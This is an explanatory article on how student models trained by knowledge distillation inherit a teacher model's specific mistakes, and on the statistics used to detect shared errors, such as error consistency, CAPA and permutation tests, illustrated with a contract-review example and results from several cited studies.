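# Inheritance of a teacher model's specific errors by students trained on its outputs

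## Distillation and why shared mistakes are informative

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The aim is usually to get a model that takes far less computation to run. The teacher is large and slow, or is a group of models whose predictions are averaged, and the student has a fraction of its parameters. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators.

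Developers now also distil because expert annotation is slow and expensive. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that using a language model to annotate training data is an attractive alternative. The teacher's outputs then stand in for the expert standard, the judgment that competent people would reach, but some of those outputs are wrong. A student can learn either the expert standard or the teacher's own way of judging, including its mistakes. Both lead to the same answer wherever the teacher is right, so only the items the teacher gets wrong can show which one the student learned.

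### A student trained on contract verdicts

Suppose a company wants a small model to review confidentiality agreements. The model receives a contract and a claim about it, such as "the recipient may make copies", and decides whether the contract entails the claim, contradicts it, or does not mention it. Koreeda and Manning defined this task in *ContractNLI* (2021), a dataset of 607 annotated contracts.

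The verdicts ought to match those of experienced lawyers. Lawyers cost a lot, so the company asks a large model for verdicts on many thousands of clauses and trains the student on those. It also pays lawyers to judge a smaller set, and their recorded answers serve as reference labels for scoring. (Reference labels are only a stand-in for the expert standard. A tired lawyer can tick the wrong box, and then a student that answers correctly will look wrong.)

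Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, ran nine language models and a cheaper structured-choice system called Jev on the 123 test contracts of the dataset, 2,091 verdicts in all. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 83%. It is therefore realistic to assume that a teacher would misjudge a fifth of the clauses, which gives a student many mistakes to learn.

### What the student trains on

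The company can pass on the teacher's verdicts in several forms. A hard label is just the chosen answer, such as "contradicted". A soft label is the full set of probabilities, say 0.70 for "contradicted", 0.20 for "not mentioned" and 0.10 for "entailed". Soft labels carry more information because the probabilities of the answers the teacher did not choose show how it generalises. In an example from Hinton and his co-authors, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, which shows that it treats a BMW as more similar to a garbage truck than to a carrot.

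Language models are often distilled through text. The teacher writes its reasoning and verdict, and the student learns to predict that text token by token, so each token acts as a hard label. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained students this way on correct answers to science questions and found that a student can pick up more than the intended skill.

Where the student has both reference labels and soft labels, the standard loss (the quantity that training pushes down) combines them:

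L = (1 − a) · CE(y, p) + a · KL(q ‖ p)

Here y is the reference label, p is the student's probabilities and q is the teacher's. CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single reference label is −log p(y). It is near zero when p(y) is close to 1 and grows as p(y) shrinks. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the possible answers k of q(k) · log(q(k)/p(k)). It measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero only when they match. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts.

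Most versions also use a temperature T. The model divides its raw scores (logits) by T before turning them into probabilities, and a T above 1 flattens those probabilities. At T = 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, which gives the less likely answers more influence on the student. Flattening also shrinks the training signal from the soft labels by a factor of about T². To compensate, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (Agarwal, Khare and Kumar, 2026) multiplies the KL term by T², as Hinton and his co-authors recommended.

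Suppose the soft label above is a teacher's mistake, on a clause that the lawyers judged "not mentioned". At T = 1, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal (1 − a) times the reference label plus a times the teacher's probabilities. With a = 0.5, that gives 0.60 for "not mentioned" and 0.35 for "contradicted", so the best-fitting student gets the clause right. With a = 0.9, it gives 0.28 and 0.63, and the best-fitting student repeats the teacher's mistake. The switch comes at a = 2/3 for this clause, and at a lower a for a clause on which the teacher is more confidently wrong. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained students at a = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which fall on both sides of the switch for this clause.

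In the contract example, most clauses have no lawyer's verdict, which amounts to a = 1, so nothing in the loss pulls the student away from the teacher's errors. The student can still outperform its teacher if it fails to fit the teacher's mistakes while fitting the rest. *JetCoRD* (2026), a paper on particle-physics classifiers, concludes that a student trained only to match soft labels can at best reproduce its teacher, which is right about the training objective but too strong as a claim about students.

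All this concerns clauses that the student saw in training, where it could repeat a wrong verdict from memory alone. If it had learned the teacher's judgment, that would also affect its verdicts on new clauses. There is good reason to think that soft labels can teach a judgment that applies to new cases. In an experiment on handwritten digits by Hinton and his colleagues, the student saw no 3s in training, yet it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set once the experimenters had corrected its bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on the other digits. If a student can learn a whole class of digit this way, it can presumably learn a habit of misreading silence in a contract as prohibition.

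### What agreement is worth

Suppose the trained student agrees with the teacher on most of a new set of clauses. The student may have learned either the lawyers' standard, which the teacher's verdicts mostly matched, or the teacher's particular way of reading contracts.

The likelihood ratio for each clause is the probability of what happened under the copying hypothesis divided by its probability under the standard hypothesis. Multiplying the initial odds of copying by this ratio gives the updated odds.

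Start with a clause that the teacher gets right. The lawyers' verdict is "entailed" and so is the teacher's. A student that learned the standard will very likely answer "entailed", and a student that copies the teacher will very likely answer "entailed". If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not move, whether there are ten such clauses or ten thousand. (If the probabilities were 0.92 and 0.90, the tiny difference would add up over thousands of clauses. But it would rest entirely on a guess about which kind of student is slightly more accurate, and nobody knows that to two decimal places.)

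A high overall agreement rate is therefore poor evidence of a connection between two models. Goel et al. point out that two unconnected models, each right on 90% of items, will agree on at least 81% of items by chance.

Suppose the contract never mentions reverse engineering, so the lawyers' verdict is "not mentioned", but the teacher wrongly answers "contradicted". A student that copies the teacher should usually answer "contradicted" too, say with probability 0.9. A student that learned the lawyers' standard also makes mistakes, but it has no particular reason to make this one. If it errs on 20% of clauses, and its errors are split evenly between the two wrong verdicts, it answers "contradicted" with probability 0.1. Each teacher error that a student repeats is therefore nine times as likely if the student copied the teacher as if it learned the lawyers' standard.

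Each teacher error that the student does not repeat is nine-to-one evidence against copying. If the teacher made ten mistakes and the student repeated seven, and the clauses are independent, the ratios multiply to 9⁷ / 9³ = 9⁴, or 6,561 to one in favour of copying. If the student repeated five, the evidence would cancel out. A real student might copy the teacher on some clauses, such as those about deadlines, and follow the lawyers on the rest. The arithmetic is only meant to show how much evidence a few mistakes can provide compared with thousands of correct answers.

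Courts treated shared mistakes as evidence of copying long before there were models to train. In 1930 a US appeals court had to decide whether a road map infringed the copyright in four older ones. Any two accurate maps of New Jersey will agree on where the roads go, and both sides accepted that a map drawn independently from public sources would have been lawful, so the plaintiff pointed to the mistakes. In *General Drafting Co. v. Andrews*, Mack (1930) counted at least sixteen shared misspellings of names, along with seventeen wrong population symbols and a river on the wrong side of a highway. The sixteen misspellings left "practically no doubt" of copying. The judge added that the triviality of many shared details strengthened the case, since a mapmaker who was merely checking his own work against a rival's would not have bothered with them.

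### Errors that need no copying

In the same judgment, Mack allowed that one or two of the misspellings might have been coincidence, or might have occurred because the defendants' mapmaker had once worked for the plaintiff and was used to its spellings. The mapmaker could have made his old firm's mistakes without looking at its maps.

A student model may share an error with its teacher because it learned the error from the teacher, or because two unrelated mistakes happened to coincide. A third explanation is that both models have trouble with the same items or are prone to the same wrong answer, so the student would have made the same error without a teacher. The two may share an architecture and much of their training text, and some items are hard for any competent model.

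Legal verdicts suggest that models can share errors without learning them from one another. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard questions, drawn from appeals on which the judges had split, to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each question had two possible winners, and the models agreed with the court's decision between 46% and 54% of the time, which is close to chance. They agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors had been unrelated. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the reason may be similar training texts and methods, or summaries that leaned towards one side. Neither explanation requires one model to have learned from another's verdicts.

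Zhang and colleagues' study of contract verdicts gives examples of attractive wrong answers. They asked Jev to judge one claim about each of 93 contracts twelve times, with some variation in the request. Jev gave the same wrong verdict all twelve times on 17 of the claims, and in 13 of those cases the contract did not mention the matter. Jev seems prone to error when a contract does not address the claim.

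The figure of 0.1 assumed that the clauses the teacher gets wrong are no harder than average for the student, and that the student is equally likely to choose either wrong verdict. If these are instead hard clauses, even a student that learned the lawyers' standard might err on 60% of them and choose the same wrong verdict as the teacher in five out of six of those errors. It would then repeat the teacher's error with probability 0.5. A repeated error would favour copying by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to one, and an error the student avoids would count five to one against it. Seven repeats out of ten, which gave odds of 6,561 to one for copying under the original assumptions, would now give about two to one against it. The same answers can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how often the student would have made those mistakes without copying the teacher.

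Scholars who use shared errors to reconstruct a manuscript's family tree have run into the same problem. They rely on "significant errors", which the University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* defines roughly as errors that several copyists could not easily have made independently and that a later copyist could not easily have corrected. Some scholars treat significance as a matter of degree and give errors different weights.

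Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, asked how best to detect a pupil who copies from a neighbour in a multiple-choice test. A pupil who doesn't copy still has some probability of matching the neighbour's answer to each question, and copying raises that probability to 1. The researchers proved that the likelihood ratio rises with the number of matching answers, whichever questions the pupil copied. Counting matches is therefore the most powerful test if the no-copying probabilities are known. In practice they are unknown, and pupils with similar schooling tend to give similar answers, so the examiner has to estimate the probabilities. One method the researchers tested estimates how attractive each wrong option is from the share of pupils who chose it among those who got the question wrong.

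With models, experimenters can measure a baseline instead of estimating it from a crowd. They train an untaught control, which has the same architecture and training recipe as the student but never sees the teacher's outputs. In the contract example, the control would learn from lawyers' verdicts alone. Its repeat rate, the share of the teacher's errors on which it gives the same wrong answer, replaces the guessed 0.1 or 0.5. If the teacher made 200 mistakes, and the student repeats 140 of them while the control repeats 100, then about 40 of the student's repeats need an explanation that involves the teacher, although nobody can tell which 40 they are.

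The control has to resemble the student closely, because different models make different errors. On the same 93 claims, Jev was right on 92% of those the contract contradicted but only 60% of those it did not mention, while Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 66% and 85%. A control built on one of these models would give a misleading baseline for a student built on the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore train each of their students a second time, with the same recipe but on the reference labels only. Mason-Williams and colleagues add a further control, which keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class. This separates the effect of the information in the teacher's probabilities from the effect of training on softened targets of any kind.

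The contract company would have difficulty getting a clean control. It turned to a teacher because it had few lawyers' verdicts, and a control trained on those few may be a worse model, which makes more mistakes and so repeats more of the teacher's by accident. The company's small model may also have been trained on text generated by the teacher before the company downloaded it. In that case the control has also learned from the teacher, and the comparison will understate how much the student copied.

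## How shared mistakes are measured

Suppose the company with the contract model tests both the teacher and the student on 1,000 new clauses that lawyers have also judged. The teacher gets 100 clauses wrong and the student 120. Both are wrong on 60 clauses, and on 45 of those they give the same wrong verdict.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
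| Teacher wrong | 40 | 60 (45 with the teacher's verdict) | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

Researchers have several ways of turning counts like these into a single number, and the results differ a good deal.

### Counts and rates

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong. Here it is (840 + 45) / 1,000, or 88.5%. It changes little with shared mistakes: it would be 84% if the student had matched none of the teacher's wrong verdicts on the 60 clauses that both got wrong, and 90% if it had matched all of them. Agarwal and colleagues use a finer measure, the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, which they call fidelity. It has a similar weakness, because it averages over all items and a good teacher is right on most of them.

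Joint errors are the items that both models get wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, the expected number would be the number of items times the two error rates, or 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 12. The teacher and student share 60, five times as many. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) uses the error Jaccard, which is the number of joint errors divided by the number of items that at least one model got wrong. In the example it is 60 / 160, or 0.375. Neither measure depends on which wrong answers the models gave, so a student that gives different wrong answers on the same clauses gets the same score as one that repeats the teacher's.

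The repeat rate depends on the answers. The student repeats 45 of the teacher's 100 errors, a rate of 45%. The student errs on 60% of the clauses the teacher gets wrong and picks the teacher's verdict in 75% of those cases, and multiplying these two rates also gives 45%. The rate is lower in the other direction, since only 45 of the student's 120 errors, or 37.5%, are also the teacher's.

A weak student will repeat more of the teacher's errors by chance. If its errors are independent of the teacher's and split evenly between the two wrong verdicts, a student that errs on 12% of clauses will repeat 6% of the teacher's errors, and one that errs on 40% will repeat 20%. The repeat rate also excludes the 900 clauses that the teacher gets right. A broken student that answered "contradicted" to everything would repeat every error in which the teacher wrongly said "contradicted".

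The same-wrong-answer rate, the 75% above, is the share of items both models get wrong on which they give the same answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use it to compare hundreds of models, because accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. For résumé ratings, which have no single wrong answer to match, they subtract the human rating from each model's rating and correlate the differences. The same-wrong-answer rate doesn't show how often two models err together, so a pair with four joint errors and three matches also scores 75%.

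### Tempting wrong answers

The same-wrong-answer rate needs a baseline. If two models both answered a question with k options wrongly, and each chose at random among the wrong options, their answers would match with probability 1/(k − 1). That is 50% for the three contract verdicts and about 33% for four-option questions. Kim and colleagues get a baseline of 12.7% for a question set in which most items have ten options.

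Real models don't choose at random, because some wrong options are tempting and some models favour a particular position in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore rejects the flat baseline and uses a permutation test that keeps each model's own distribution of wrong answers. In effect, the test shuffles one model's wrong answers among the jointly missed questions, counts the matches, and repeats this many times to see how often the shuffled answers produce at least as many matches as the real ones. The test needs a fair number of joint errors, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 had only 12. They matched more often than the shuffled answers did, but the result (p = 0.07) missed the usual threshold.

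Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, make a similar correction with a formula. Their misclassification agreement is

(observed matches − expected matches) / (1 − expected matches),

where both terms are shares of the joint errors. The expected share comes from how often each model gives each label on those items. If the teacher and student both split their wrong verdicts evenly between two labels, the expected share is 0.50 and the score is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.50. If both say "contradicted" on about three-quarters of the clauses, the expected share rises to about 0.63 and the score falls to about 0.33.

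For a student and its teacher, this correction can hide the inherited error an investigator is looking for. Suppose the student has learned the teacher's habit of reading silence as prohibition. On the 60 joint errors, each model answers "contradicted" 57 times and "entailed" three times, with the exceptions on different clauses. They match on 54 of the 60, or 90%. Chance alone would give 90.5%, so misclassification agreement is slightly below zero. The permutation test has the same problem, because both methods count matches that come from a general leaning towards one label as chance, when the student may have learned that leaning from the teacher.

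Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, take the baseline from other models instead. They had 38 models answer each question five times. For each pair of models, they use the wrong answers of the other 36 to calculate, question by question, how likely it is that two of those answers match. If that probability averaged 0.75 on the contract company's joint errors, the popularity of the wrong verdicts would be enough to account for the student's 75%. An inherited habit can still be detected with this baseline, provided the other models don't share it.

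### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image classifiers and people recognise objects in the same way. Accuracy cannot settle that, because two systems can make equally many errors on different pictures. They therefore recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong and compared the two records picture by picture. The observed overlap is the share of items on which the two are both right or both wrong. If i and j have accuracies p_i and p_j and err independently, the expected overlap is

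c_exp = p_i · p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

and error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a measure borrowed from studies of how far human raters agree:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

In the contract example, the observed overlap is (840 + 60) / 1,000 = 0.900. The expected overlap is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804. Kappa is therefore 0.096 / 0.196, or about 0.49, so the two models achieve about half of the overlap possible beyond chance.

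Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, show that kappa's numerator can be written as twice the covariance between the two systems' records of right and wrong answers. They describe error consistency as a measure of whether two systems find the same items difficult. This is different from measuring whether one system learned from the other. Geirhos and colleagues cautioned that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can work quite differently and always return the same list.

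The records show only whether each answer was right or wrong, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. If the lawyers label a clause "not mentioned", the teacher "contradicted" and the student "entailed", the clause adds as much to the observed overlap as it would if both models had given the same verdict. The student in the example could have disagreed with the teacher on all 60 joint errors, for a repeat rate of zero, and error consistency would still be 0.49.

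### CAPA

Goel and colleagues designed CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) to fix this. It keeps the form of kappa but changes both ingredients. For each item, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own output probabilities:

agreement on one item = sum over the options k of p(k) · q(k)

CAPA averages the agreement between teacher and student over all items. For example, the teacher wrongly gives one clause 0.70 for "contradicted", 0.20 for "not mentioned" and 0.10 for "entailed". A student that gives 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, in the same order, has an agreement of 0.42 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.49. A student that gives 0.60 for "entailed", 0.30 for "not mentioned" and 0.10 for "contradicted" has an agreement of 0.19. Both students are wrong, so error consistency would score them alike.

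The expected agreement is

p̄ · q̄ + (1 − p̄)(1 − q̄) · m

where p̄ and q̄ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and m is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The last factor assumes that a model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

Where probabilities are not available, as with many commercial models, Goel and colleagues give probability 1 to the chosen answer. In the example, observed agreement is then the raw agreement of 0.885, expected agreement is 0.792 + 0.012 × 0.5 = 0.798, and CAPA is 0.087 / 0.202, or about 0.43. CAPA would have been 0.21 if the student had matched the teacher on none of the 60 joint errors, and 0.50 if it had matched on all of them. CAPA therefore depends on which wrong answers the models choose, but it stays well above zero even for a student that never repeats the teacher's wrong answers,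 because the two models are still right together more often than expected by chance. With only two options, models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so this version of CAPA reduces to error consistency.

When CAPA is calculated from probabilities, it also depends on how confident the models are. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models choose the same answers to two questions, correctly on one and incorrectly on the other. Error consistency is 1.00, but CAPA is 0.21 because the models' confidence differs and is mostly modest. Goel and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it may be one when comparing two unrelated models.

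CAPA can be seriously misleading for distillation. For example, a teacher might always give 0.70 to its chosen verdict and 0.20 and 0.10 to the others, and be right on 90% of clauses. When it is wrong, it gives 0.20 to the right verdict. A student that reproduces these probabilities exactly on every clause has an observed agreement of 0.54 and an expected agreement of about 0.48, so its CAPA is only 0.11. If the teacher were certain of every verdict, a perfect copy would score 1. A difference in CAPA between two students may therefore reflect their confidence rather than what they learned, particularly if one of them trained on flattened probabilities.

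The assumption of evenly spread errors matters less if the aim is only to rank pairs of models. For their own measure, Tieman and Markou divide the number of items with a shared wrong answer by the number on which at least one model is wrong (45 / 160 in the example), and correct it with their question-by-question baseline. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, this measure's rank correlation with CAPA was between 0.87 and 0.98. But a ranking of pairs does not show how much of a particular student's score comes from tempting wrong answers.

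### Kappa as a copying probability

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple model for interpreting an error consistency value such as 0.49. On each item, one classifier copies another's outcome, right or wrong, with probability c. Otherwise, it produces its own outcome independently.

If the two classifiers have the same accuracy, kappa equals c, the probability that the second copies the first. Let e be the overlap expected from independent errors. The outcomes always agree when the second classifier copies and agree with probability e otherwise, so the observed overlap is c + (1 − c)e. To get kappa, we subtract e, which leaves c(1 − e), and divide by 1 − e, which leaves c.

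If the accuracies differ, kappa equals c times a correction factor f. For right-or-wrong outcomes, with t as the accuracy of the classifier that the other copies from,

f = 2t(1 − t) / (1 − e)

In the example, f is 0.18 / 0.196, or 0.92, so c is 0.49 / 0.92, or about 0.53. This is the difference between the student's error rate on clauses the teacher gets wrong (60%) and its error rate on clauses the teacher gets right (6.7%). If the teacher were copying the student, c would be 0.45, because the model is not symmetric.

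The factor f is 1 when the copied classifier is right on half the items. For comparisons with people, Klein and colleagues therefore advise choosing test items that people answer correctly about half the time. The contract company could do something similar by testing the student on the 100 clauses its teacher got wrong and 100 drawn at random from the ones it got right. If the student erred at the same rates as before, error consistency on that set would itself be 0.53.

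In the copying model, one classifier takes from the other only whether it got an item right or wrong, not a particular wrong answer. Shared difficulty produces the same pattern, so "copying" should not be taken literally. For example, if two classifiers that never saw each other's outputs both misjudge 40% of 200 hard clauses and 2.5% of 800 easy ones, with independent errors within each group, each is right on 90% of clauses overall. They share about 32 errors, where the simple formula predicts 10, and their error consistency is 0.25. The copying model would put the copying probability at 25%, although neither classifier copied the other.

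### Limits from unequal accuracy

Two models with different accuracies cannot be right and wrong on exactly the same items, so their kappa must be below 1. Geirhos and colleagues show that the observed overlap is at most 1 − |p_i − p_j|. In the example, this maximum is 0.98, which the student would reach if its 120 errors included all 100 of the teacher's. Kappa would then be 0.176 / 0.196, or about 0.90.

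The ceiling on error consistency matters little when the teacher and student are similarly accurate, but it falls quickly as the gap in accuracy widens, and distillation often pairs a strong teacher with a much weaker student. If the teacher is right on 95% of items and the student on 75%, error consistency cannot exceed 0.27, even if the student repeats all of the teacher's errors and the repeat rate is therefore 100%.

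The same limit affects the paper that introduced the measure. Geirhos and colleagues found that error consistency between people and image networks was close to zero on line drawings. But one of their subjects recognised 89% of the drawings and ResNet-50, a standard network, recognised 14%, so error consistency between those two could not have been higher than about 0.04, whatever strategies they used. The silhouette experiment allowed a much more meaningful comparison because the accuracies were closer, with people averaging 75% and the networks 54%.

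If exactly one classifier makes no errors, kappa is zero however many errors the other makes, and if neither makes any, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a statistical study of a million two-by-two tables, finds that kappa also becomes unstable when one of the four cells is nearly empty. It favours Holley and Guilford's G, which is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. For right-or-wrong records, however, G doesn't correct for the agreement that two accurate models would reach by chance, as kappa was meant to do. The teacher and student in the example have a G of 0.80, but two models with the same accuracies and independent errors would already have a G of 0.61.

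### Confidence intervals

Kappa depends on a small number of joint errors, so it varies considerably from one test set to another. Klein and colleagues point out that several influential comparisons reported kappa without a confidence interval. They recommend computing one with the bootstrap, which involves drawing as many items as the test contains, at random and with replacement, recomputing kappa, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

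In their simulations, with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines reported by an earlier benchmark. Intervals were wider for classifiers that were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. With few items, the estimates were also too low, because some resamples contained no errors by one of the classifiers and so gave a kappa of zero. They recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, and no higher than 90%, a limit many teachers will exceed on the task they teach.

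Klein and colleagues then applied the method to published results. The Model-vs-Human benchmark had compared 52 vision models with human observers on distorted photographs. Its main conclusion survived: people's errors were more consistent with one another's than with any model's. The order of the models was much less secure, since no model's interval was clear of its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, which ranks models partly by how closely their behaviour matches people's, the top model stood out, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second. (The individual answers were not available for Brain-Score, so those intervals came from simulations with the copying model.)

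Their method also tests significance by comparing the measured kappa with values simulated for classifiers that err independently. A student and its teacher can easily exceed those values, since capable models tend to err alike even when neither taught the other. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue that raw scores mean little without a baseline, and they use the agreement between different people's errors as theirs. For distillation, the natural baseline is the untaught control.

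Suppose the company trains such a control. It also makes 120 errors, but only 40 are on items the teacher got wrong, and it gives the same wrong verdict as the teacher on 24 of those.

| Measure, against the teacher | Student | Untaught control |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 88.5% | 84.4% |
| Joint errors | 60 | 40 |
| Repeat rate | 45% | 24% |
| Same-wrong-answer rate | 75% | 60% |
| Error consistency | 0.49 | 0.29 |
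| CAPA without probabilities | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Raw agreement differs by about four points between the student and the control, while the repeat rate nearly doubles. With 1,000 clauses, the standard large-sample formula gives 95% intervals for error consistency of about 0.40 to 0.58 for the student and 0.20 to 0.37 for the control, so the difference is clear. With 400 clauses and the same proportions, the intervals would overlap, at 0.35 to 0.63 and 0.15 to 0.42.

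The student and control could still differ even if their intervals overlapped. Because both models answered the same clauses, the company can resample the clauses, compute both kappas on each resample, and take an interval for the difference. Athreya and Malladi note that this kind of paired comparison is tighter than comparing two separate intervals, because a clause that is hard for every model affects both scores at once.

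## Wrong answers shared by models that did not teach each other

The untaught control in the contract example repeated 24 of the teacher's 100 errors, but that number was invented. Several studies have compared the mistakes of real models from different developers. Their results give a rough idea of how often two models make the same errors when, as far as is publicly known, neither learned from the other.

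### How often unrelated models match

Kim and colleagues took most of their data from two public leaderboards based on multiple-choice questions. Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions the average was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Agreement was above the random rate for 97.5% of model pairs on HELM and for every pair on Hugging Face.

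Kim and colleagues also report that on both leaderboards, a typical pair of models from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 24% of the questions that at least one of them got wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, this figure and the same-wrong-answer rate together imply a repeat rate of roughly 34% on HELM and 30% on Hugging Face. So a student that repeated a third of its teacher's errors on questions like these would be repeating no more of them than an unrelated model of average accuracy does.

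Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how the same-wrong-answer rate depends on what two models have in common.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pair from different developers | 60% | 40% |
| Same developer | +2 points | +7 points |
| Same base architecture | not available | +8 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +14 points | +5 points |

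On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer. Shared origins mattered more on Hugging Face, where many entries are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. But the 40% in the table, which is three times the random rate, is for pairs that share neither a developer nor an architecture.

Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues compared résumé ratings from 20 models and found that, for a typical pair from different companies, the models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. Both of the correlations between models probably overstate how much the models have in common. An unusual human rating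 shifts every model's error on that résumé in the same direction, and an event that surprises one sensible forecaster will tend to surprise the others.

### Stronger models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues looked more closely at the effect of capability, using 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They used 11,828 exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer because a company may distil one of its models into another. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks, and also within individual subjects.

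The models' confidence also affects CAPA, so it could explain part of this rise, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other similarity measures, and Kim and colleagues used a rate that ignores probabilities.

Goel and colleagues also tested whether hard questions could explain the trend. They grouped questions by how many models got them right and found that average CAPA was nearly the same at every level of difficulty, and slightly higher for the hardest. They concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so the check does not show whether stronger models are still more alike on equally hard questions.

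A small comparison of architectures bears on the choice of an untaught control. Falcon3 comes in two versions of the same size, one a transformer (the usual design for language models) and one using a different design called Mamba. Goel and colleagues compared both with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy.

| CAPA on MMLU-Pro and similar questions | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
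|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons are the most alike despite their different designs, which suggests that training data matters more than architecture. After instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good responses), the Falcon transformer is more similar to competing models than to the other Falcon. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models on similar instruction data. In the larger set of models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models.

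### Fifteen models on Colombian law

The highest rate of shared wrong answers comes from a legal benchmark. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. Accuracy ranged from 58% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

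The 87% is hard to compare with chance because Manrique and colleagues give no baseline and do not specify whether it measures agreement between pairs of models or the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. Random choice would give 33% for pairs. It would give a higher figure for the share choosing the most popular option, which cannot be below 50% when only two models fail.

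In their test of majority voting, the 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of questions. The actual vote was right on 84.3%, which is worse than the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but wrong answers often outvoted the right one.

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers took as a sign that shared answers depend more on competence than on shared training. But they counted right answers as well as wrong ones, so the grouping is poor evidence on whether models from one company make the same mistakes.

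### Comparing wrong answers with shuffled ones

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* includes a small test with a better baseline. It compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered every question many times, and its most frequent answer counted as its final answer.

A small example shows how the permutation test behind its baseline works. Suppose two models both miss four questions. The first answers C, C, D and A, and the second answers C, C, D and B, so they match on three. The test keeps the first model's answers fixed and rearranges the second's in every possible way. The 12 distinct arrangements average 1.25 matches, and only the original gives three. The p-value is the share of arrangements with at least as many matches as the original, which here is 1/12, or about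 0.08. Three is the most matches these answers allow, so even the best possible result would miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

The real test had more questions, but not many.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Average after shuffling | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

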